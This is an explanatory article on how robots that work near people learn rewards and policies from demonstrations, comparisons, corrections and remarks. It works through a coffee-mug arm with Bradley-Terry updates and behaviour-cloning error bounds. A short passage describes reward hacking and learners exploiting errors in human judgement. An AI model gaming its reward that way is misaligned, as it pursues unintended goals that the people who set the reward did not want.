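# Teaching robots that work near people from few demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

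## How robots learn what people want from demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

Robot learning from human feedback is a branch of robotics for tasks whose goal nobody has fully written down. A person shows the robot what to do, answers questions about its behaviour, or pushes it onto a better course, and a learning algorithm uses that input to determine how the robot acts. These methods matter most for robots that share a room with people, where good behaviour depends largely on personal preferences, such as whether the robot should keep well clear of people or finish the job quickly.

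A common example is a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the arm lowers the mug to a table while a person sits nearby. It may tilt the mug until the coffee spills, or carry it higher than the person likes. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adds a laptop to the table.

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of the arm's states and actions. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a trajectory. For the mug, Merker and colleagues use four features: its distance from the laptop, its distance from the person, its height above the table, and how upright it stays. A *reward function* combines the features into a single score that represents what the person wants. It can rank trajectories but cannot move the arm. A *policy* is the rule that moves the arm, by mapping what the robot senses to what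 it does next. It may do so without any explicit account of why one trajectory is better than another.

Human input comes mainly in three forms. In a *demonstration*, the person performs the task by guiding the robot's arm by hand or operating it remotely. In a *comparison*, the person sees two trajectories and picks the better one. In a *correction*, the person changes what the robot is doing, for instance by pushing its arm away from a laptop. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combined all three on one seven-jointed arm, with tasks that included carrying a cup close to a table. A *query* is any request the robot makes for human input, and the *query budget* is the number of queries, or the amount of human time, that the robot may use.

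### Why engineers do not simply write the reward

An engineer could give the arm points for reaching the far end of the table and subtract some for every second it takes. The arm might then carry the coffee straight over the laptop, because the score doesn't penalize that. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes this kind of failure as a negative side effect of leaving something important out of the reward. Testing can miss the omission. In the paper's main example, the designer, Alice, considers only places without lava, where a robot that avoids lava behaves the same as one that ignores it. Similarly, testing the arm on an empty table wouldn't show whether it avoids laptops.

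Even a designer who remembers every feature must still choose the weights, such as how much clearance from the laptop is worth ten centimetres of clearance from the person. Abbeel and Ng raised this difficulty in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade off the different aims. Specialists struggle with this too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight sanity checks to reward functions from earlier driving research and found flaws almost everywhere. A flawed reward function can also lead to reward hacking, in which the learner finds an effective but unintended way to collect reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces such cases to flaws in the reward function or gaps in the training environment, but notes that the boundary between the two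 is unclear.

A handwritten reward can still be useful. *Inverse Reward Design* treats it as evidence about the intended reward, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that a limited number of targeted adjustments, learned from comparisons, may be enough to fix one. But handwritten rewards face a more basic obstacle in homes because, as Losey and colleagues point out, different people have different objectives, and these change between tasks and even from day to day. If one person wants hot coffee kept well away and another wants it within reach, a reward fixed at the factory can't suit them both.

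Learning the reward also carries risks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports continuing disagreement over how far human feedback solves the problem, partly because a learner may exploit errors in human judgement much as it would exploit errors in a written score.

### Human time is the scarce resource

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that every attempt on a real robot uses time, equipment and energy, and often a person to supervise it or reset the scene. Recent papers measure how long it takes to collect demonstrations by remote operation. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds per demonstration, including resets. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), remote operation takes two people and yields 38 demonstrations per person-hour, or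 roughly 95 seconds of human time each. *Duet* (2026) reports an average of 228 seconds per successful trajectory over four tasks, with a range of 139 to 322 seconds.

These figures come from different tasks and count different things (Duet divides the total elapsed time by the number of successes alone), so they are a poor guide to which equipment is best. They do give a rough idea of the time needed. At these rates, twenty demonstrations of a single task would take from 16 to about 107 minutes, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants help with a simple task such as moving a cup of coffee.

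Sahoo, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, write the constraint down. If c(τ) is the operating time needed to obtain a successful demonstration τ, and D is the whole set of demonstrations, the problem is:

maximise the trained policy's average success, subject to Σ c(τ) ≤ B, with the sum over all τ in D

Here B is the budget. The same form fits comparisons and corrections if c is the number of seconds each answer or push takes. Whoever chooses the kind of feedback has to decide how many comparisons one correction is worth.

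### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

Suppose the person has guided the arm past the laptop several times. One way to use the recordings is to copy them by adjusting a policy until its action in each recorded situation matches what the person did. This method requires recorded actions that the robot can carry out itself, but it doesn't require a list of features or a model of the table.

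Many current systems start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Sahoo and colleagues tested one on five long tasks, such as taking bread off the top of a closed box and putting it inside. The model failed every attempt before task-specific training and succeeded in an average of 60% after training on 20 demonstrations per task. In those demonstrations, a planning program did the routine picking and placing, and a person operated the robot for the rest.

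The alternative is to infer the reward and let a planner search for a trajectory that scores well. This also requires features and an assumption about how behaviour relates to reward. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that nobody can infer a reward from a policy without such an assumption.

The two routes carry over to new situations differently. If someone moves the laptop to the other end of the table, a copied policy has to rely on similar scenes from its training, which pretraining may or may not have supplied. An inferred reward with a weight on distance from the laptop still applies, so the planner can use it to find a new path. In a similar example from Losey and colleagues, a person corrects the robot to move closer to one table, and it then moves closer to a second table as well. But a reward generalises only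 as far as its features do, so if no feature registers the glass of water beside the laptop, no choice of weights will make the robot avoid the glass.

Engineers can also combine the routes. Kaufmann and colleagues note that interactive feedback can refine a policy that first learned by copying.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. Many reward functions make any given behaviour optimal, including one that is zero everywhere, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified this as the central difficulty. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward was linear in known features and had the learner match the expert's feature totals. Under such a reward, this is enough to equal the expert's performance even if the weights stay unknown. Many policies can match the same totals, so *Maximum Entropy Inverse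 Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chose the probability distribution over trajectories that matches them and adds no other preference. The model was fitted to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and its predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the real ones, against 72% for a model that assumed the fastest route. Learning from comparisons began separately, in two independent papers of 2011. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) developed a version for robots and simulated cars that selects its own questions, because people find it hard to demonstrate with a many-jointed arm and hard to put a number on a trajectory. With pretrained policies, a robot may now recognise a mug and follow a written instruction before its owner teaches it anything. Recognising the mug does not establish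 how near the person wants the coffee, and Gao and colleagues caution that recognising a new cup does not establish how to grip it.

### Rewards, choices and the rationality coefficient

Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in one state s of the robot, and Φ(ξ) for the totals along a trajectory ξ. In the simulations of Merker and colleagues a trajectory has 21 waypoints, so each total adds up 21 readings. The usual reward is a weighted sum:

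R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖΦₖ(ξ)

The weights w measure how much each feature matters to this person, and learning the reward means estimating them. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) defends the weighted sum, which looks restrictive, on the ground that the features can be arbitrarily complex. For example, if distance from the person matters only within half a metre, the feature can be defined to vary only within that range, and the reward is still a weighted sum of features.

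People do not always pick the option that their own reward favours, so the robot needs a model of how reward shapes choice. The standard one is the *Boltzmann-rational model*, in which a person picks option c from a set of options with probability

P(c | w) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′)), with the sum over every option c′ in the set

The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. Standard methods use one fixed β for all the feedback, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes, although people also make systematic errors that a single number cannot represent. Because β and w appear only as a product, doubling every weight and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so researchers have to fix the scale by convention. Merker and colleagues, for example,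 limit the length of the vector w to 1.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies this formula to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, with a different set of options for each. If a demonstration counts as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown, the sum in the denominator becomes enormous, and much of the technical work in this field is computing or approximating it. For a correction, Losey and colleagues assume the person picks a trajectory with higher reward that stays close to the robot's own plan. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, instead converts each correction into a comparison in which the person prefers the corrected course to the planned course it replaced, and tests the idea on 876 corrections from 120 people.

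A comparison has only two options, A and B, and the formula becomes easy. Dividing numerator and denominator by exp(β R(A)) gives the *Bradley-Terry model*:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

*MAVRL* (2026) uses this form to simulate human answers, with each reward divided by the length of the clip. The probability of each answer depends only on the scaled difference β [R(A) − R(B)]. If the difference is 2.2, then exp(−2.2) is about 0.11, and the person chooses the better option with probability 1/1.11 = 0.90. If it is 0.85, then exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, and the probability is 1/1.43 = 0.70. At zero, the probability is 0.50. Under this model, three in ten answers about a fairly close pair go against the person's own reward, so the robot should not treat any single answer as proof.

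### Updating the belief after one answer

The robot's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each possible reward function. After each answer, the robot updates its belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each set of weights w by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose trajectory A swings wide of the person and passes close to the laptop, while B does the reverse. On a scale from 0 to 1, A scores 0.8 for distance from the person and 0.3 for distance from the laptop, and B scores 0.3 and 0.8. The trajectories are otherwise equal, and β is 5. The robot considers four reward functions, all equally likely at first. The person picks A.

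| What matters to the person | Weights (person, laptop) | Scaled difference, A minus B | Chance of picking A | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly distance from the person | 0.94, 0.06 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Rather more the person | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Rather more the laptop | 0.33, 0.67 | −0.85 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Mostly distance from the laptop | 0.06, 0.94 | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

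In the top row, A earns 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.77 and B earns 0.33. The difference is 0.44, and multiplying it by 5 gives 2.2. Multiplying each prior of 0.25 by its chance gives 0.225, 0.175, 0.075 and 0.025. These add up to 0.50, and dividing each by 0.50 gives the last column.

One answer has raised the probability that the person matters more than the laptop from 0.50 to 0.80. The other two candidates still have some probability, which is useful if the person misread the video. With a very large β, the same answer would have cut both to zero, and no later answer could have raised them again. The robot can also act on the belief while it is still uncertain. Because the reward is linear in w, a trajectory's average reward over the belief equals its reward under the average weights, which are now 0.71 for the person and 0.29 for the laptop. A planner that uses these weights gives the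 person more room without ignoring the laptop.

After a second answer, the robot repeats the calculation with the last column as the new starting point. This requires answers to be independent once w is fixed, which *Improving through Interaction* assumes for successive rankings. Real weights vary continuously, so a table of four rows cannot cover them. Merker and colleagues represent the belief by a large sample of weight vectors. Losey and colleagues keep only the most probable vector, because their robot has to learn while the person is still pushing it.

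The person's answer did not show the robot how much they care about keeping the mug upright. Both trajectories kept it equally upright, so the weight on uprightness cancels out when the two are compared, and repeating the question would not help. Uprightness remains an *underspecified feature*, meaning one that matters to the person but about which the feedback so far provides little information. To learn that weight, the robot has to show a pair of trajectories that differ in how far the mug tilts.

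## Choosing which kind of feedback to ask for

The robot could find out how much the person cares about an upright mug by showing them two clips that differ in tilt and asking which they prefer. It could also ask them to guide the arm through the task, rate a clip out of five, or say what was wrong with it. Or it could start carrying the coffee and see whether anyone pushes the arm to correct it.

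| Kind of feedback | What one item can tell the robot | What it costs the person | Skill it needs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A workable route, and rough weights for the features the person had in mind | The most physical effort, and often a minute or more | Control of an arm with many joints | Neglected features look like preferences |
| Comparison | Which of two trajectories is better (at most 1 bit) | Watching two clips | Judgement only | Close pairs get near-random answers, and the reason stays hidden |
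| Rating | Whether a trajectory is acceptable (1 bit), or a score out of five (at most 2.3 bits) | Watching one clip | A steady standard from clip to clip | People use the scale differently |
| Correction | Which way to change this trajectory, at this point | Attention throughout the run, and a push | Quick reactions, and being within reach | The robot has to make the mistake first |
| Spoken or written remark | Which feature to change, and in which direction | Watching one clip, then speaking or typing | Putting the problem into words | The robot links the words to the wrong feature, or has no such feature |

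### How much one answer is worth

One *bit* is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. A person who picks one of n options conveys at most log₂ n bits, which gives the limits in the table. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) see the one-bit limit as a basic weakness of comparisons, because the robot learns which option the person prefers but not why, and so has to ask many questions.

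Most answers provide much less information than the limit. In the earlier example with four candidate reward functions, the robot started with 2 bits of uncertainty, and one answer reduced this to about 1.68. The answer provided only about a third of a bit because a person with any of the four sets of weights would sometimes have given the other answer.

A demonstration could convey much more information, up to 10 bits if the robot treats it as a choice among 1,000 possible ways to carry the mug. In practice, it gives information only about the features the person was paying attention to. Merker and colleagues attribute this to limited working memory and model it by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient, which is zero for a feature the person ignored.

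Suppose someone guides the mug carefully around the laptop without thinking about how close it passes to their elbow. The recording still contains the mug's distance from the elbow at every moment. A robot that uses a single β for all features will infer from the near miss that the person likes the mug close, so the demonstration makes its estimate of that preference worse. In the simulations of Merker and colleagues, much of the improvement seemed to come from discarding what the demonstrations implied about neglected features.

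By contrast, a remark such as "keep it further from me" tells the robot which feature to change and in which direction, but not how much further or what the person would give up in exchange.

### One belief for every kind of feedback

It isn't obvious how a robot should combine a push on its arm with a person's answer about which of two clips is better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every kind of feedback as a choice the person makes, often implicitly, guided by the reward. Someone who pushes the arm away has chosen that push over other pushes and over doing nothing, and someone who switches the robot off has chosen that over letting it continue. The Boltzmann formula then works for every kind of feedback, as long as an engineer specifies which options each kind gives the person and what trajectory each option would lead to.

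This example starts from the belief after the first comparison, which was 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. The arm starts on a middle trajectory that scores 0.5 for distance from the person and 0.5 for distance from the laptop. The person can leave it alone or push it onto trajectory A (more room for the person) or trajectory B (more room for the laptop). The example ignores the effort of pushing and keeps β at 5. The person pushes the arm onto A.

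| What matters to the person | Chance of this push | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly distance from the person | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Rather more the person | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Rather more the laptop | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Mostly distance from the laptop | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

In the top row, A earns 0.77, the middle course 0.50 and B 0.33. Multiplying by 5 and taking exponentials gives 47.0, 12.2 and 5.2, and 47.0 divided by the sum of all three is 0.73. The last column comes from the same multiplication and rescaling as before. After one answer about clips and one push, the probability that the person matters more than the laptop has risen from 0.80 to 0.93.

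If the person had left the arm alone, the same calculation would have treated that as a choice too, and moved the belief slightly towards the two more balanced candidates. That would be a mistake if the person was looking at their phone and hadn't chosen to leave the arm alone.

The formula puts all the feedback on one scale, but the result still depends on how reliable the engineer thinks each kind is. With β at 10 for the push, the remaining probability that the laptop matters more would be 3% instead of 7%.

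Crude assumptions about what each kind of feedback means also cause errors. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), from Oregon State University, describes a method that asks a person to demonstrate a safe action, then labels the robot's planned action unacceptable if it differs. In the mug example, if a person guides the arm to the left of the laptop, the robot would learn that going right is unsafe, even if both routes are fine. The method also asks people to pick the safer of two actions, and if the two are equally safe, it marks the one they didn't pick as unacceptable.

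### What each kind costs the person

Merker and colleagues compared the effort of comparisons and demonstrations using NASA's Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Twelve people answered comparisons about the coffee task, and a separate group of 12, from an earlier study, had guided an arm by hand to correct its behaviour. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for hand-guiding (p = 0.002). Overall workload averaged 17.4 and 24.2, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.205).

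The index averages six items, so physical demand accounts for about two-thirds of the overall gap. Without it, the averages are 20.1 and 22.7. This suggests that comparisons reduce physical effort more than mental effort, although a test with groups of 12 could easily miss a moderate difference in mental effort. The test also used a favourable version of comparisons, in which the robot told people which feature to focus on. In the same study, such explanations significantly reduced the perceived workload of answering.

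The Oregon State researchers found a similarly small difference. Thirty people practised four feedback formats with a robot arm and rated the workload of each from 1 to 7. The only significant difference was between approving or rejecting a single action, which averaged 2.11, and guiding the arm to a safe position, which averaged 2.62.

There is little other evidence to compare with these results. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies in which real people trained robots with feedback, and they cite only five that measured cognitive load. About half of the 20 had fewer than 25 participants. They also warn that feedback formats that need heavy processing, such as language or video of a person's movements, make it harder to find out why the robot learned a particular reward.

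Kinds of feedback differ in risk as well as effort. Comparisons can use simulated clips, so the robot can ask about spilling coffee without actually spilling any. Merker and colleagues used simulation because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm is unsafe. A safety filter would solve that problem but would also hide the bad trajectories, and a reward learned only from acceptable behaviour tends to score bad behaviour too highly. Corrections can't avoid the risk through simulation, because the person has to see the real arm going wrong.

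### Asking for the reason as well as the verdict

If a comparison gives too little information, the robot can ask people what they would change. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, showed people one clip at a time and had them type a remark such as "move farther from the stove".

The method uses two neural networks. One turns a trajectory into a list of numbers φ, and the other turns a remark into a list ψ of the same length. Their training data consist of pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. After training, φ + ψ stands for the trajectory the person is asking for, even though the robot has never produced it. A reward model r then learns from two kinds of comparison, both using the Bradley-Terry formula:

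- r(φ + ψ) should exceed r(φ), because the person wanted the change.
- r(φ + ψ) should exceed r(φ + ψ′) for other possible remarks ψ′, because the person could have made one of those instead.

The second kind applies reward-rational choice to words. A person who mentions the stove could have mentioned speed instead, so distance from the stove probably matters more to them than speed. In simulation, learning from both kinds worked better than learning from either alone.

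Ten people then tried the method on a real arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 remarks and answered 20 comparisons, with half starting with remarks and half with comparisons. They rated the language method 23.9% higher on average across the survey questions, and each language query took 11.3% less time than a comparison, including typing. Nine of the ten found language time-efficient, and one found comparisons time-efficient. Eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for language.

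These results are encouraging, but the group was very small, and all ten participants had just used typed remarks in another experiment, which Hirota and colleagues acknowledge may have biased them. Preparation also took a lot of data, with 321 trajectories and 496 sentences for a single kitchen scene, and the system could only use remarks about objects in that data. In two simulated scenes, the networks matched a remark to the right direction of change in 83% and 85% of test cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Hirota and colleagues later had the robot choose which clip to show, which raised ratings by a further 8.31% over random clips.

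Another approach, freeform preference learning, asks people to compare two clips separately on several qualities, or axes. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one clip it uses its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People struggle to say which is better overall, but they can easily say which is cleaner and which is gentler on the toast. A reward model learns to score a video on any named axis, and the policy takes a target score for each one. The owner can later ask for more speed or more care by changing the targets, without retraining.

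The freeform method reached an average success rate of 0.75 on four real tasks, with 20 trials per method on each. The best alternative, which copied demonstrations and successful attempts, reached 0.37. Policies trained on overall verdicts reached 0.34, even when people compared 800 to 1,625 pairs per task, while the freeform method used only 239 to 325. This is good evidence that the extra detail helped, beyond the benefit of having more clips to learn from. The evidence that people should name the axes themselves is weaker, because the researchers fixed the axes in advance for three of the four tasks. People wrote their own only in the toast task, where they produced 41 different labels.

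Torne and colleagues also report that people gave each label about 1.85 times faster, because they gave several labels each time they viewed a pair. But judging a pair on five axes would take around 2.7 times as long as giving a single overall verdict. A company preparing a robot for sale could pay people to judge 300 pairs this way, but someone who wants a robot to carry their coffee across a table would probably give up long before that.

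### Letting the robot choose the format

*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* lets the robot switch between formats as it learns. It first picks situations in which its predictions have disagreed most with people's feedback, then gives each format f a score:

score(f) = ψ(f) × V(f) / C(f) + a bonus for formats it has rarely received

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will respond in that format (unrelated to the ψ for remarks above), C(f) is the burden on the person, and V(f) is the information gain. The method estimates V(f) from how far the last feedback in that format differed from the robot's predictions. The robot asks for the format with the highest score.

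We can use the first part of this formula to estimate how much information a demonstration must yield to be as worthwhile as a comparison. Suppose a comparison takes ten seconds, yields a third of a bit, and always gets an answer. A demonstration that takes 48 seconds, the figure from *Real2Sem2Real*, would have to yield about 1.6 bits. If the person agrees to only half of the requests for demonstrations, it would have to yield about 3.2 bits.

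In the main study, 30 people taught a robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box past obstacles, some of them fragile. Before teaching, they practised each feedback format and rated how likely they were to respond in it and how much effort it took. Each person then worked with four versions of the robot. The average penalty for collisions was 3.83 when the robot chose both the situation to ask about and the format, and 10.50 when it always asked for demonstrations. When the robot chose the format but picked situations at random, the penalty was 11.55, so choosing the situation mattered at least as much as choosing the format.

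The comparison with an older method that also chooses among formats is less convincing. That method scored 5.00, and the gap of 1.17 is slightly less than one standard error of the new method's average. The new method's workload rating was also lower, at 2.34 against 2.64, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two. The study supports mixing formats over relying on demonstrations, but provides little evidence on whether this scoring rule is the best way to mix them. The new method also assumes that people's feedback is accurate, and the researchers tested it only in settings divided into discrete positions, such as a grid on the tabletop.

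### A rule for the mug, and the case against it

For the mug, a reasonable rule is to start with one demonstration, if the person can move the arm comfortably. This gives the robot a workable route and a rough idea of what the person wants. The robot should then play back its own attempt and invite a remark, since a remark like "keep it level" identifies a feature it neglected. Next, it should use comparisons to settle the trade-offs, which most people would find easier to judge from two clips than to put into numbers. The robot should respond to a push whenever one comes, but it shouldn't rely on pushes to learn about tilt, because someone would have to see hot coffee start to spill before pushing.

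None of these studies tested that sequence, and there is a good case for something simpler. Each extra format is another thing for the person to learn, and the engineer has to specify another set of options and another β, either of which could be wrong. The measured savings in overall effort are small and uncertain, and most of Yang's participants found plain comparisons convenient. Only four features matter in the mug task, and all of them are already on the robot's list. One demonstration followed by a few comparisons may well be enough. Merker and colleagues gave participants only ten comparisons per task.

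Remarks are most useful when the person cares about something the robot has no feature for, such as the glass of water beside the laptop. But even Yang and colleagues' language system would have missed the glass unless its training data had included glasses.

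## Learning from a few demonstrations

A robot can copy the actions in a demonstration or infer the reward behind them. When demonstrations are few, a copied policy tends to drift off the demonstrated route, while an inferred reward can put its weight on the wrong feature.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

*Behaviour cloning* treats a demonstration as a set of worked answers. The person guides the arm across the table, and at every step the robot records the state s (its joint angles and the positions of the mug, the laptop and the person) and the action a (the arm's next movement). A ten-second carry at ten steps a second yields 100 such pairs, and five demonstrations yield 500. Training then adjusts a policy π, usually a neural network, to make the total error as small as possible:

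minimise Σ ‖π(s) − a‖², with the sum over all recorded pairs

To carry the mug by itself, the robot senses the state, takes the action that the policy gives, senses the new state and repeats.

The policy is trained on states produced by the person's movements, but when the robot runs it, each state results from the robot's own earlier actions. An error of a centimetre puts the mug somewhere the person never took it. The policy has no examples from there, so its next error is likely to be larger.

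Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the person visited, the task has T steps, and each step off course costs one point. In the worst case, a single mistake ruins everything after it. The chance of making any mistake is at most εT, and a ruined run costs at most T, so the expected loss is at most

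εT × T = εT²

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 points, which is the whole task. Under this bound, a policy that is right 99% of the time could still fail completely. The bound is pessimistic, since even a robot that never recovers from a mistake would lose only about 37 points on average. But in the worst case, doubling the length of a task can quadruple the loss.

The drift is smaller if the expert also labels the states that the robot reaches, as in the DAgger procedure from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The policy then trains on the kind of states it reaches when it runs. If one wrong action loses the robot at most μ points before it gets back on course, the expected loss is at most about μεT. With μ = 1, that is 1 point instead of 100.

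The bound depends heavily on μ, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call the recoverability parameter. μ is small when mistakes are easy to correct, such as carrying a mug two centimetres off its route. If one bad tilt spills the coffee and ruins the rest of the run, μ can be as large as T and the bound returns to 100.

### Later theory

Foster and colleagues also showed that the squared term can often be avoided without extra labels. They analyzed whole runs instead of single steps. If a policy would depart from the person's actions somewhere on 20% of runs, the chance that it agrees with all of 20 demonstrations is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so 20 demonstrations will usually rule it out, however many steps each run has. If training chooses among N candidate policies using n demonstrations, the chosen policy should depart from the person's actions on no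 more than roughly log(N)/n of runs. The loss on each of those runs is at most T, so the average loss grows with T, not T².

Foster and colleagues found that labelling the states the robot itself reaches brings no general advantage if the expert always does the same thing in the same state, a single policy is used at every step, and the set of candidate policies includes the expert's own. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss didn't grow as the task got longer.

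These conditions may not hold for robot arms. A person can see things the robot's camera can't, so the robot may have no available policy that matches what the person does. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors can then build up again.

People sometimes slip when demonstrating a task. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from an expert who sometimes acts at random. It examines how many demonstrations a learner needs to match what the expert would have done without the slips. When the demonstrations are recorded in advance, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the expert slips on 5% of steps, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain no slip. When the expert instead labels the states the learner reaches, the number grows only polynomially. The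 experiments used arithmetic and language tasks, so it's unclear how much this matters for someone guiding a robot arm, where slips are mostly small wobbles.

The most serious complication is that an arm's actions are continuous. A policy can match a chess move exactly, but its joint speeds will always differ a little from the person's, so counting exact agreements no longer works. The outcome depends on whether these small differences shrink or grow. Over 100 steps, a 1 mm deviation that shrinks by 5% at each step almost disappears, while one that grows by 5% at each step reaches 13 cm, enough to take the mug over the laptop.

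Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such exponential growth can happen even when the arm is stable by itself and the expert moves smoothly. In their proof, two possible machines respond differently to the same commands, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which one it has. A smooth policy that imitates the expert well on one machine destabilises the other. In a simulation of a system built to be hard in this way, every learned policy eventually produced larger errors than sending no commands at all. This is a worst case, and the problem didn't appear in the walking robot of Foster and colleagues, which also had continuous actions. But it means that a low training error doesn't guarantee a safe run.

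Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices help under stated conditions. The first is *action chunking*, in which the policy outputs a short sequence of actions and the robot carries them all out before sensing the state again. This stops the policy from reacting to its own small errors at every step. It works if the robot settles by itself, as an arm does when a low-level controller holds it to the commanded position. The second is to add random disturbances while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings show how to recover. In one simulated walking task, random noise did about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

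Executing actions in chunks and adding random disturbances to demonstrations both have drawbacks next to a person. A robot that takes ten actions a second in chunks of eight can't respond to the person's movements for 0.8 seconds at a time, unless a separate system is monitoring them. Random disturbances during a demonstration could spill a drink, so an empty mug is safer.

### How few demonstrations a pretrained policy needs

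Pretraining gives behaviour cloning a better starting point. In the *TANDEM* experiments, one person could collect the 20 demonstrations needed per task in an afternoon. But the model trained on them still failed four times in ten, which is too often for a task like serving hot coffee. Because a planning program did part of each demonstration, it's unclear how well the model would have done with 20 recordings made entirely by an untrained owner.

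Some of these models round each movement to the nearest of a fixed set of values so they can predict actions the way a language model predicts words. Rounding adds an error that more demonstrations don't remove. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the resulting loss grows only polynomially with the task's length if the arm is stable and the policy changes smoothly from state to state. It also shows that evenly spaced values are safer than values chosen by a learned compression method, which can look accurate on the demonstrations but still lead to large losses.

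It is still hard to predict how many demonstrations a new task will need. Gao and colleagues point out that anyone who reuses a skill has to find out how much further interaction it needs and whether the robot keeps its earlier abilities after adapting.

### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

A robot that only copies 20 demonstrations doesn't learn why the person swung wide of the laptop. With inverse reinforcement learning, the robot tries to infer the reason. The mug example can illustrate this with the three routes used earlier to explain a push. Route A gives the person more room, scoring 0.8 for distance from the person and 0.3 for distance from the laptop. Route B reverses those scores, and the middle route scores 0.5 for both. The person demonstrates route A three times and the other two routes once each.

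The Bayesian version updates the belief as before, with one factor for each demonstration:

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(w) × P(ξ₁ | w) × P(ξ₂ | w) × … × P(ξₙ | w)

Here ξ₁ to ξₙ are the demonstrated trajectories, and each probability comes from the Boltzmann formula, with the three routes as the options. With β at 5 and the same four candidates as before, all equally likely at the start, the result is:

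| What matters to the person | Chance of A | Chance of middle | Chance of B | Belief after five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly distance from the person | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Rather more the person | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Rather more the laptop | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Mostly distance from the laptop | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.73 | under 0.01 |

The five demonstrations together have probability 0.73³ × 0.19 × 0.08, or about 0.006, under the top row. Their probability under the second row is slightly higher, at 0.008, because someone who cared almost entirely about distance from the person would rarely have taken B.

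Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for a single set of weights instead. It compares the average features of the demonstrations with the averages that the current weights predict, and changes each weight in proportion to the gap:

change in wᵢ ∝ (demonstrated average of feature i) − (predicted average of feature i)

The demonstrations average 0.64 for distance from the person and 0.44 for distance from the laptop. With both weights at zero, the model predicts all three routes equally often, which gives 0.53 for both features. So at first the weight on the person rises and the weight on the laptop falls. The laptop's weight later rises again, because someone who didn't care about the laptop would have chosen the middle route more often than B. The averages match when the weights reach about 6.6 and 4.4, and the model then predicts the three routes in the same proportions as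 the demonstrations. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, with a β of 11.

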